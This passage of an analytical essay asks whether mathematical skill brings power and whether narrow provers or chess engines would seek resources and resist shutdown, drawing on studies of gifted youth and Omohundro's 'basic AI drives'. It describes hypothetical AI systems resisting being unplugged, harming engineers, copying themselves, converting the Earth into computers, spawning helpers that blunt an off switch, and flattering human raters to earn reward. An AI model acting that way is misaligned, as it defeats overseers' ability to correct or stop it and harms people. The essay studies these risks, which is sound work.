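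The comparison also needs a third network, because practice with any highly structured data might make a network learn faster. This network could first train on formal material unrelated to proofs, such as records of moves in invented games. Suppose the prover needed 10,000 practice deliveries to become competent, the game-trained network 12,000, and the untrained network 100,000. Most of the prover's advantage would then come from experience with structure in general. If the game-trained network also needed 100,000, Yudkowsky's case for shared methods would look much stronger.

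Researchers could try a simpler version with no extra training by turning each delivery puzzle into a theorem, which states that some sequence of at most twelve moves delivers every parcel. A prover could prove it by giving the moves. A good result would show that the prover can plan in any situation described to it exactly. Conventional planning software has done this for decades, so the result would be less alarming than it sounds.

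Two systems described earlier come close to meeting the first half of the clean test. The prover with three axioms and the one that trained on its own conjectures both went on to prove theorems that people had written, so what they learned carried over to unfamiliar problems. But those theorems were in formal languages the systems already knew, so proving them is closer to a variation of the same task than to a different task.

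## Does mathematical skill give human mathematicians power in the world?

If skill at mathematics tends to bring skill at gaining power, mathematicians should have more power than other equally clever people. We can check this against the lives of past mathematicians. A few have had a great deal of power, but famous examples are a poor guide to how common this is, and the largest studies measured something broader than mathematics.

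### Famous mathematicians, powerful and otherwise

Jim Simons broke codes for an American defence institute in the 1960s, ran the mathematics department at Stony Brook University and won a leading prize in geometry. He then turned to trading and founded Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm that hired mathematicians and scientists to search for patterns in prices. He was worth roughly $30 billion when he died in 2024. His methods were mathematical, but he needed decades of market records to find the patterns and could not have derived them from geometry alone.

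Codebreaking counts against the idea that mathematical skill is strategically inert, although the great power it produced went to governments rather than to the mathematicians. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the Enigma cipher machine, using the theory of permutations and documents that a German spy had sold to the French. Alan Turing later helped Britain read Enigma messages on a large scale. Rejewski held minor office jobs after the war, and a British court convicted Turing in 1952 for a relationship with another man.

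Nicușor Dan won gold medals with full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 1987 and 1988, and earned a doctorate in mathematics in Paris. Back in Romania, he campaigned against illegal building in Bucharest, lost two elections for mayor, won the third, and became the country's president in 2025.

Mathematical skill often brings little power, however. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down both the Fields Medal (the most famous prize in mathematics) and a million dollars, and withdrew from public life. Cédric Villani accepted his Fields Medal and won a seat in the French parliament, but he failed to become mayor of Paris and lost the seat after one term. Most eminent mathematicians teach and write papers, and few people outside their field have heard of them.

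A rough calculation about Dan shows how misleading a hand-picked case can be. If 200 countries each get a new leader every five years, there are 40 new leaders a year. About 120 million people were born each year around 1970, so roughly one in three million of them will lead a country. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) counts 4,710 people who took part in the olympiad between 1981 and 2000. At the ordinary rate, a group that size would produce about 0.0016 national leaders, and this one has produced at least one, more than 600 times as many. But the only reason to do this calculation for olympiad participants is that Dan was one. If a former junior chess champion had won the Romanian election, the same calculation would make chess seem to lead to power.

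A fair test starts with a group of people chosen for their early ability and finds out what happened to all of them.

### Gifted children at midlife

The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Ordinary school tests are too easy to tell the highest-scoring children apart, so these children took the SAT, an American college entrance test, at about 12 or 13, four or five years early. Lubinski and Benbow (2006) point out in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* that IQs in the top 1% run from about 137 to more than 200, over a third of the whole range. The study has followed more than 5,000 people in five groups.

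*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* reports on two groups, 1,650 people in total, about four decades after they were found to be in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning at 13. By midlife, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies, and 2.4% were attorneys at major firms or organisations. About 8% held a patent, compared with about 1% of American adults. Men in the older group had a median income of $140,000, while the median for American men of similar age was $43,000. These figures may slightly overstate the group's success, because only about 72% of those contacted replied, and people with successful careers may be more willing to describe them.

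Higher scorers were more successful even within this select group. Of the children who scored at least 500 out of 800 on either half of the SAT, 30% later earned a doctorate (including degrees in law and medicine), compared with 50% of those who scored at least 700. Of those with a mathematics score in the top 1 in 10,000, 19% had a patent by their mid-30s.

The advantage persists among people with similar education. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* followed 1,586 people from the top 1% in ability for more than 25 years. At each level of highest degree, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports similar results after allowing for university quality.

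Other research has found weaker effects. *Privileges among the privileged* followed German pupils from an academically selected group and found that intelligence at 16 did not bring the expected benefit in occupational prestige or income at 30. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) cites a correlation of about 0.2 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in the general population, which means that ability accounts for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in achievement. That estimate relies mainly on a questionnaire in which people describe their own achievements, and it leaves out studies of gifted groups.

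Nature (2016) drew a much stronger conclusion from Stanley's project, that the precociously gifted "outweigh the rest of society in their influence". One way to test this is to look at people who already have influence. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* found that about half of a broad group of American leaders had attended a university or graduate school where the average student scored in the top 1%. The figure was 90.1% for academics who attended the World Economic Forum in Davos, but only 20.6% for members of the House of Representatives, who make laws. These figures probably overstate how much test scores contribute to influence, because elite universities also provide useful connections and admit many children of the rich.

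### How much of this success is due to mathematics?

Very few of the study's participants became mathematicians. In the oldest group, 0.4% of the men had a doctorate in mathematics by age 33, while 7.9% had a law degree and 12.4% had a master's degree in business. The top executives and attorneys in the midlife survey probably owed little of their success to proving theorems.

The test also measured more than mathematics. Most of the children had never studied algebra, so Lubinski and Benbow think the mathematics section tested reasoning more than it does for older pupils. They also treat the sum of the mathematical and verbal scores as an excellent measure of general intelligence in able children. If children selected by such a test become successful adults, that mainly shows that very intelligent children often do well.

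To isolate the effect of mathematical skill, researchers would have to compare people with the same general ability but different strengths. The project has made this comparison for the type of work people choose. It also tested 563 of the children on spatial skills, such as imagining how an object looks from another side. Those whose strengths were mathematical and spatial tended to go into engineering and computing, while those with a verbal advantage favoured the humanities and social sciences.

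By age 48, 160 of the 563 participants had a patent or a refereed publication. Their SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in the field of that work, and their spatial test scores accounted for another 7.5%. According to Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007), the 18 participants with tenure-track posts in mathematics or science at the 50 best American universities had averaged 697 on the mathematics test as children, and none had scored below 580.

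So a specifically mathematical gift seems to lead people more towards technical work than towards power. The evidence is weaker than it could be, because the comparison was between kinds of creative work and didn't count how many ministers or chief executives came from each group.

Many mathematically able people may also lack power because they never tried to get it. *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence* examined the abilities and preferences of 677 gifted children and which of them were eminent by age 50. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that about 12% were, and that interests and values measured at 13 helped to predict the type of career in which they succeeded. The article compares the gifted to tall children, many of whom do not want to play basketball. In the midlife survey, when asked what made their lives worth living, 60% of the men and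 69% of the women in the older group mentioned family, while 12% and 14% mentioned work.

### What became of the olympiad contestants

The olympiad is a better measure of mathematical skill than an early SAT. Contestants face six unfamiliar problems in geometry, number theory, algebra and combinatorics, worth seven points each, and most of the work is finding proofs. Agarwal and Gaule linked the 4,710 participants to databases of doctorates and publications, then compared people with different scores, controlling for country and year of competition.

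Each extra point scored at the International Mathematical Olympiad was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The average score was 16 and the standard deviation was 11, so a contestant one standard deviation above average was about 11 percentage points more likely to earn the doctorate than an average contestant. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments.

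These results are impressive evidence of success in mathematics, but they provide almost no evidence about power. Only 22% of the participants took a doctorate in mathematics, and the study contains little information about the rest. For the 2,272 medallists, the researchers searched online and recorded whether each person worked in academic mathematics, another academic subject or industry, or had no online profile. These categories don't include political office, and a medallist who ran a bank would be counted under industry along with one who maintained its software.

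Contestants from poor countries were 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same olympiad score, and they produced 34% fewer publications. They were also no more likely to appear in other academic subjects or in visible industry jobs. So even within mathematics, what people achieve with a given level of skill depends heavily on where they live. If the skill were easy to convert into money or influence, one might expect more of these contestants to have overcome poor universities and a lack of funds. Some may have done so in careers that the search missed, but Agarwal and Gaule describe the contestants as having a "strong natural comparative advantage in one very particular activity".

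### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from human mathematicians when he told Ngo that a machine's skill at proving theorems might carry over to making tools and manipulating people. He argued that being good at theorems did not help our ancestors leave more children, so natural selection cannot have built a faculty for proving them. People can prove them anyway, so they must be reusing faculties that evolved for other purposes.

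The trouble is that any evolved mathematician would look like this. Suppose theorem proving does not need general faculties at all, and a specialised machine could do it better. Humans would still have to use whatever faculties they had, because evolution gave them nothing else. Bayes' rule makes the point exactly. If G is the hypothesis that theorem proving requires general faculties, and E is the observation that human mathematicians use them, then

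$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(\text{not } G \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)}.$$

Since E is close to certain whether or not G is true, the last fraction is close to 1. Someone who gave G a 50% chance before considering human mathematicians should still give it about 50% afterwards. People do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes, and a system built only for mathematics may lack those abilities.

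Human mathematicians show that one mind can be good at both proving theorems and politics, but their example cannot show that the two abilities must occur together.

Differences between people are more informative than the fact that mathematicians evolved. If mathematics used the same faculties as dealing with people, those who excelled at one would usually excel at the other. *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* describes tests of 144 gifted 13-year-olds. Those gifted in mathematics did better at spatial and other non-verbal reasoning, while those gifted in verbal reasoning did better on language and general knowledge. This suggests that mathematics draws more on some faculties than others. But the tests did not measure persuasion or leadership, and only exceptionally able children took them.

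Ngo suggested another reason why humans may be unusually general. The human genome has about three billion letters, or about 750 megabytes of information, while an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Parents therefore cannot pass on most of what they know through their genes, and each child has to learn it afresh. Ngo argued that without this bottleneck, individual people would be much worse at new tasks. Training a neural network sets its connections directly, so a prover could store a vast amount of specialised mathematical knowledge and might need less general ability.

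One objection was that most of the genome appears to do nothing, which would be odd if space were so scarce. But mutations in useless DNA can be harmless, whereas evolution must keep correcting them in the useful part, so useful information could still be hard to maintain. A better objection is that training may also favour compact, general solutions. A solution that depends on only a few of a network's connections leaves the others free to take almost any value, so training has more ways to reach it. If this is right, artificial networks may be under some of the same pressure to generalise, even without a genome.

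### How far the comparison carries over to machines

Human mathematicians also have advantages that a formal prover lacks. Before Dan saw his first olympiad problem, he had spent years learning a language, making friends and finding out how adults behave. He needed all this to win an election. A prover trained only on Lean has learned none of it, so the careers of human mathematicians probably make it look more dangerous than it is. The comparison fits a general model better, because it has been trained on far more text about people than Dan will ever read.

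In other respects, an AI system could do more than the careers of human mathematicians would lead us to expect. Perelman could refuse a million dollars because he alone decided how to use his talent. A company that owns a capable AI system can assign it to finance or codebreaking whether or not the system has any ambition, so the modest aims of most mathematicians are no reason to expect the same restraint from AI systems.

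The largest difference between AI systems and human mathematicians is that developers can copy an AI system and run it faster. If one mathematician in a thousand had a gift for trading like that of Simons, mathematicians as a group would have little influence on markets, and the base rate would correctly reflect that. But if a developer trained a thousand systems and found one with that gift, the developer could run ten thousand copies of it. The danger from AI may therefore depend on whether any system has such an ability, while human base rates measure only how common the ability is among mathematicians. Copying a prover that knows only formal proofs would still achieve nothing unless the prover had some useful ability outside mathematics.

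## Does choosing what to prove require a model of mathematicians?

A prover trained only on formal proofs can work without information about people as long as people supply the theorems. To choose its own, it needs a way to tell which theorems are worth proving, and that may require some information about the mathematicians who will judge the result.

Almost all true statements are worthless. For example, a program can make 499,500 more theorems from any 1,000 by joining pairs of them with "and". *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) argues that as AI makes conjectures easy to produce, choosing among them becomes the bottleneck.

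The axioms of mathematics do not help with choosing what to prove. Venkatesh, in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, quotes the American mathematician Edward Huntington on this point. Once someone asks whether "a and (b or c)" can be rewritten, the axioms of logic permit only one answer, "(a and b) or (a and c)". But the axioms give no reason to ask the question, which Huntington traced to "the realm of human volition".

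### Two accounts of good mathematics

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston judges mathematicians by whether their work helps people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. He mentions people who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't really want them. He also discusses the four-colour theorem, under which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the proof, and that mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true. To apply his standard, a machine would need some idea of what people already understand.

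Thurston was partly defending himself, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics. Readers often forget this context, according to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026). Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that understanding comes on many levels, and that someone of Thurston's extraordinary ability should be careful about generalising from his own experience.

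Tao, in *What is good mathematics?*, lists 21 qualities that mathematicians value. Some, such as exposition, teaching and public relations, involve an audience. Others belong to the mathematics itself. In a strong theorem, a weak assumption leads to a surprisingly large conclusion. A definitive theorem may classify every object of some type. A useful lemma helps to prove many later results, which a program could count without knowing that people exist.

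Tao sees no obvious way to combine the 21 qualities into a single ranking, partly because different fields need different things at different times. But he notices that work that is good in one way tends to lead to work that is good in others. His example is Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a positive fraction of the whole numbers includes evenly spaced sequences of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. A lemma from the proof proved useful across graph theory and in computer science. Tao therefore tentatively conjectures that there may be a universal notion of good mathematics. If so, a program that pursued only the structural qualities might still find much of the mathematics that people value.

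Structure and human value can also come apart. A group is a system with a multiplication that can always be undone, and textbooks define it with several axioms. William McCune used a program called OTTER to prove that one is enough:

$$x\cdot\big(y\cdot(((z\cdot z^{-1})\cdot(u\cdot y)^{-1})\cdot x)\big)^{-1}=u.$$

No definition of a group has fewer axioms, but Venkatesh says he could never use this one in his course.

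### Programs that choose their own problems

Douglas Lenat's 1970s program AM used 243 hand-written rules to decide which concepts to develop. One rule was to look at extreme cases, so once AM had the concept of a divisor, it examined numbers with very few divisors and found the primes. It also produced Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded that AM owed much of this success to the programming language Lisp. AM stored concepts as short Lisp programs and made new ones by slightly changing old ones. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short program often gives another meaningful concept. As the programs grew longer, these changes gave meaningful concepts less often, and AM's progress slowed. So human taste entered AM through both Lenat's rules and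 a language that people had designed with mathematics in mind.

Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It proposed limits on a quantity and kept a new limit only if it held for every graph in the program's collection and was tighter than all earlier limits for at least one of those graphs. This rule includes nothing about people, yet it produced conjectures that mathematicians cared about. In 1988, Fan Chung proved one of them, that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no two joined.

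A later program, HR, scored concepts with simple formulas. Its "comprehensibility" score was 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build the concept, so a concept built in five steps scored 0.2. Its "applicability" score was the share of known cases that fit the concept. For instance, 25 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are prime, so primality would score 0.25.

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, compared these formulas with learned ones. A program started with a few definitions and built new ones, using a measure of interestingness to decide what to develop next. The researchers counted how many of 180 concepts and theorems from a number theory textbook it rediscovered in a minute. To learn better measures, they had a language model write small scoring programs, and an evolutionary search kept those that led to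 the most rediscoveries. One version of the search, EvoAbstract, also saved useful pieces of earlier scoring programs for reuse. These are the average numbers of rediscoveries:

| Measure of interestingness | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Equal mix of HR's formulas | 6.6 | 5.9 |
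| GPT-4o's measures, without evolution | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Evolved measures | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| Evolved measures with reuse (EvoAbstract) | 9.6 | 24.0 |

The evolved measures use only structural features, such as how many examples a concept has. But the search kept the measures that led towards the contents of a human textbook, so the reward reflected human taste. Even the best measures missed most of the 180 items. They also rated equality too highly, which led to many redundant statements.

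A measure can work without using human choices. For example, the prover that trained on its own conjectures selected ones it could barely prove. This is a good way to find practice material, but a statement that is hard for one prover may not interest anyone.

### Predicting what mathematicians single out

Gangloff studied choices that mathematicians had already made in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Contributors list the main results at the top of each file, link some theorems from four curated lists and give some theorems names. Gangloff measured features of each theorem, such as the length of its statement and proof and the number of layers of earlier results it depends on, then fitted a weight to each feature. For comparison, Gangloff also used a general language model to judge each theorem's significance from its statement.

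| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the tower of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features and language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

A score of 0.783 means that the formula ranks a theorem that contributors listed as a main result above an unlisted theorem from the same subfield 78.3% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. When the language model also saw the proofs, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to the model having learned which results people teach and treat as landmarks.

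A single set of weights worked almost as well as a separate set for each kind of choice. On main results, it scored 0.758 instead of 0.783, so it kept

$$\frac{0.758-0.5}{0.783-0.5}\approx 91\%$$

of the improvement over guessing. For the other two kinds of choice, it kept 98% or more. The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long for their statements, rest on many layers of earlier results and draw on several subfields. Weights fitted on Mathlib also predicted which theorems in another library, Metamath, appear on a well-known list of 100 theorems, with a score of 0.769. Weights fitted on Metamath itself scored 0.778.

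So a good deal of mathematicians' taste is visible in the structure of formal mathematics. This result still depends partly on people, because people's choices set the weights, and one feature was how improbable the statement was under a language model.

The formula was much worse at finer choices. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of real theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the formula ranked the real theorem above its variants in only 33% of groups, compared with 21% for random choice. It also did poorly on definitions, scoring 0.609. A definition's use in later work was a better guide, but that information isn't available when a program has just invented the definition.

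### What mathematical text reveals about its authors

A prover that learned its taste from mathematical writing would also learn some things about the writers, partly from their notation. Huntington drew circles around his plus signs to remind readers that the symbols were undefined while still letting them think of ordinary addition. Carl Friedrich Gauss chose the sign ≡ for numbers that leave the same remainder because it looks like an equals sign. A system could infer from such choices that its readers reason by analogy with what they already know.

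Venkatesh concludes that one familiar concept in number theory, arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime, stands out partly because it suits human minds. He compares his own approach to an Olympiad problem with AlphaProof's. The problem asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops depending on n. Like most number theorists, Venkatesh began with remainders after division by a prime, because most of school algebra still works with them. With remainders after division by 6, by contrast, 2 × 3 gives 0, and ordinary division breaks down. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime.

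Thurston observes that mathematicians break proofs into intermediate results to avoid holding too much logic in their heads at once. The size of the lemmas in a human-written library is therefore weak evidence about human memory.

Papers also reflect the tastes of individual mathematicians. Gangloff looked at which results authors chose to state in their introductions and found small but stable differences between authors. Citations reflect the preferences of later readers, though less clearly. When later papers cited one result from a paper but not another, the features ranked the cited result higher only 56.9% of the time.

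Information about what referees accept may be the most sensitive. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes a "smell" that experienced mathematicians use to judge an argument before they check its steps. An argument smells good if it has a clear strategy, explains where the difficulty lies and resembles earlier successes. Klowden and Tao add that busy referees rely too much on this sense when papers are long. A system that had read enough papers could learn to write a false proof that smells good.

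Mathematical writing reveals little about people. Thurston points out that mathematicians talking in private use gestures, pictures and sound effects, most of which don't appear in their papers. Formal libraries leave out even more. Neither papers nor formal libraries contain much about money, family or fear, which someone would need to know about to manipulate a person over anything other than mathematics.

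### From taste to persuasion

Knowing which theorems people like is different from knowing how to change what they think. Gangloff's formula has about 15 weights, which are enough to roughly describe a taste in theorems but not a reader's weaknesses. A prover could use the formula without having a model of humans that would help it deceive them.

The greater danger comes from how developers reward a system for interesting results. If the reward is a fixed formula, the system may learn to exploit it, for example by padding its proofs if long proofs raise the score. The likely damage is dull theorems and wasted time. If mathematicians rate each new conjecture, the system can also gain by influencing the raters. It might learn, for example, that mentioning a rater's favourite problem in the introduction earns higher marks whether or not the conjecture is any good. This problem led Kumar and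 Garrabrant to argue against human models, and it can arise even when the subject is pure mathematics.

Lean's kernel can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a theorem is interesting. Developers can limit the opportunity for persuasion by accepting only formal statements, without introductions, and by training on mathematicians' past choices.

Developers often take the easier route of asking a general language model what is interesting. The complete system then contains a detailed model of humans, even if its prover does not. Gangloff's results suggest that simple features could often replace the language model in a formal library. On ordinary papers, though, where most of the structure is implicit, features of the statements scored only 0.529, while the language model scored 0.669.

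### Letting people choose every theorem

A prover that attempts only statements chosen by people does not need to judge which statements are interesting. It must still choose lemmas, but it can judge them by whether they help to prove the target. People have already posed thousands of open problems that it could attempt.

With such a prover, people lose the questions nobody has thought to ask and the new definitions that might prompt them. Tao (2026) warns that when people aim AI only at designated problems, they lose insights, collaborations and new targets. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. If so, mathematicians who submit statements and get back proofs they cannot follow will gradually become worse at choosing statements. This would make it even harder to name a useful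 theorem, which was already the main obstacle for Yudkowsky's provability oracle.

### Understanding as the goal

Many leading mathematicians object to measuring progress by problems solved. On September 11, 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and 24 others, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but describe solving them as only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy sources of new ideas, and that AI's ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians develop them. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

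Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, writes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that some mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding, while others seek understanding mainly to solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind objects, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb.

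Gowers also reports that his research group had tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, and that language models now succeed without those insights. So a machine can prove theorems that mathematicians care about without anyone building a theory of mathematicians into it. But language models learn from what mathematicians write, so they may have acquired much of the same knowledge implicitly.

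A system needs to know more about people to help them understand mathematics than to choose problems. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have traditionally received credit for a new proof. An explanation has to suit its reader. Thurston lists several ways to think about a derivative, including as a speed, the slope of a tangent, and what a function looks like under an ever stronger microscope. He also gives one in terms of cotangent bundles that would baffle most students. To choose well among these, a system must know who is reading and what that person already understands.

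A developer could have an isolated prover find the proofs and a general model explain them. The prover could then work without a model of people. The general model would need detailed models of people, and to explain the hardest proofs it would also have to be very good at mathematics.

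## Would a system built only to play chess or prove theorems seek resources and resist shutdown?

A theorem prover with no model of people could still be dangerous if it tried to take over more computers or stop anyone from switching it off. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to do both unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies, which he calls drives. If he is right about theorem provers, the claim about goals is false even for systems whose subject has nothing to do with the world.

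### The chess robot

Omohundro presented his argument at a conference in March 2008. Another speaker had discussed the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro responds that even a chess robot could do harm.

Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it and, if an engineer keeps trying, to stop that engineer permanently. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to put copies of itself in other places, to protect against accidents. It would resist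 anyone who tried to make it value checkers, because it would then play less chess. Since its goal is only to win at chess, it would give no weight to the harm these actions cause.

Omohundro said that the argument applies however engineers build the system, and he included theorem provers in his list of possible designs.

### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

*Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes an AI that tries to prove the hypothesis by turning all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Writers often credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, though the entry says only that it "possibly" comes from him. Around 1990, Minsky told his student Eric Drexler that a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the resources of the universe into computers.

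In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned more generally that people run a greater risk the more freedom they give a servant or machine to choose how to achieve their goals, and that they may discover too late that it misinterpreted those goals.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes an agent whose only final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis. The agent might turn the Earth into computing material and resist being switched off. Giving it a goal that it can finish may not help. Bostrom notes that an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep recounting them, because it would never be completely certain of the number. An AI that had found a proof could likewise keep building new programs to check it. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would have no reason to stop if checking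 had no downside.

### What the argument needs

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to protect itself from being turned off, because it can't play when it is off. This inference works for a robot that knows it has an off switch and can act to prevent its use.

To seek resources, a system needs a goal that more resources would serve, a model in which it can gain them, and actions that would gain them. Omohundro assumes such actions are available, because his definition of an intelligent system includes the ability to act in the world.

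In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separate the claim that an AI could develop these drives from the claim that it very probably would. They consider the weaker claim almost certainly true. The stronger one requires extra assumptions, including that an AI will turn itself into a maximiser of some numerical score. Omohundro expects this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every trip.

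Armstrong and his colleagues reply that an agent, like most people, may have inconsistent preferences without losing much in practice. An agent might also avoid becoming a strict maximiser because it could lose something it values but can't put into the score. They suggest treating Omohundro's agent as a simplified model, like an economist's supply and demand curves, and asking how a real design differs from it.

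### A prover with a fixed budget

A theorem prover with a limited number of attempts would be more likely to reach its goal if it had a larger budget and was not interrupted. Suppose it works on one theorem at a time, and each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a proof that the kernel accepts. The prover then succeeds 63% of the time with 1,000 attempts and 86% of the time with 2,000. If an operator switches the machine off at the start of one run in ten, the success rate with 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to 57%.

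At each step, the prover chooses the tactic a that gives the highest value of

$$P(\text{accepted} \mid s, a, B),$$

where s is the current list of hypotheses and goals in Lean. B is the same whichever tactic the prover chooses. Nothing in s represents the budget, the processors or the operator, so the prover can't compare a future in which it has more attempts with one in which it has fewer. For Omohundro's drive to appear, the budget would have to depend on the action:

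$$P(\text{accepted} \mid s, a, B(a)).$$

In this prover it doesn't, so the drive has nothing to act on.

Training will not create a drive to enlarge the budget either, because no tactic has ever earned a reward by doing so. Developers could add the number of remaining attempts to s, which would help the prover decide when to abandon a slow approach, but the prover still couldn't get more attempts.

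Omohundro warned that a powerful system will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. That is a good reason to distrust a password that separates a capable agent from the rest of a computer. But the warning doesn't apply to this prover, because it can't attempt anything that a barrier would need to block.

### A chess engine trained by self-play

The same analysis applies to a chess engine that learns by playing against itself. Its state is the board position, its actions are the legal moves, and its developers limit how much it can search before each move. A higher limit would make it stronger, but no legal move can raise the limit.

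A chess engine pursues instrumental goals. It captures pieces and protects its king because both help with almost any route to checkmate. Omohundro was right that such goals emerge without anyone programming them in, but here they concern only the board.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the European research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, goes further and argues that a chess program cannot by definition pursue its goal outside the game, because the goal has no meaning there. This describes ordinary chess engines well, but a program's moves can still affect real computers. In 1997, students at the University of Texas held a contest between programs that played a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One team used simulated evolution to develop its player, which learned to place marks extremely far away. Opposing programs ran out of memory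 trying to store a board large enough to include the distant mark, crashed, and lost.

Those moves were all legal, and the winning program had no model of computer memory. Evolution selected it because it won. So a system can learn to exploit something outside its game without representing it, as long as its legal moves affect that thing during training.

A chess engine could gain resources in a similar way if it also calculated during its opponent's turns. A confusing move would make the opponent think for longer, which would give the engine more time to calculate. Training against opponents that slow down when confused could then favour confusing moves because they give the engine more computation. The engine would be seeking computing power, although it could gain only the time left on its opponent's clock.

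The blog post accepts that the conclusion changes if the system can take a wider set of actions. It says that if someone teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill people, nobody should be surprised when the drone kills its opponent.

### Adding features one at a time

Developers have good reasons to build a prover with fewer restrictions than the fixed-budget one. Some of the features that make it more useful also make parts of Omohundro's argument apply again.

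If the prover can call a computer algebra program, and its budget counts its own attempts but not the tool's work, it can gain resources by calling the tool. Training could then teach it to rewrite large searches as algebra problems, even if it has no internal representation of the tool as a separate program. Developers can remove this incentive by counting the tool's work against the same budget.

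Letting a system run code gives it far more possible actions. Developers can't list everything a program might do, as they can with a short set of tactics. If the machine's settings permit it, a program can start other programs, use idle processors and open network connections. Commands also return information, so a system that can look up which processors are available begins to form a model of the resources it could gain. Developers may grant the ability to run code without noticing. Lean can run other programs while it processes a file, so a prover that writes arbitrary Lean code may have many more actions available than one that chooses from fixed tactics.

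Delegation lets a system enlarge its own budget. The prover with 1,000 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. If it can start ten helpers with 1,000 attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995%. Delegation also makes an off switch less effective, because stopping one agent no longer stops the work. Omohundro expected that a system unable to modify itself might build other agents to do what it could not. A limit on the number of helpers works only if it also covers any helpers that they start.

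Memory across problems mainly affects the goal. A prover that starts afresh with each theorem, and is rewarded only for that theorem, gains nothing from staying on until tomorrow. Suppose instead that it works on one theorem a day and its reward is the number it proves in a year. With 1,000 attempts at each day's theorem, it proves about 231. If it can spend the first day doubling the number of daily attempts, it proves nothing that day but about 315 by the end of the year. If only the first day counted, spending it this way would only reduce the prover's chance of a reward.

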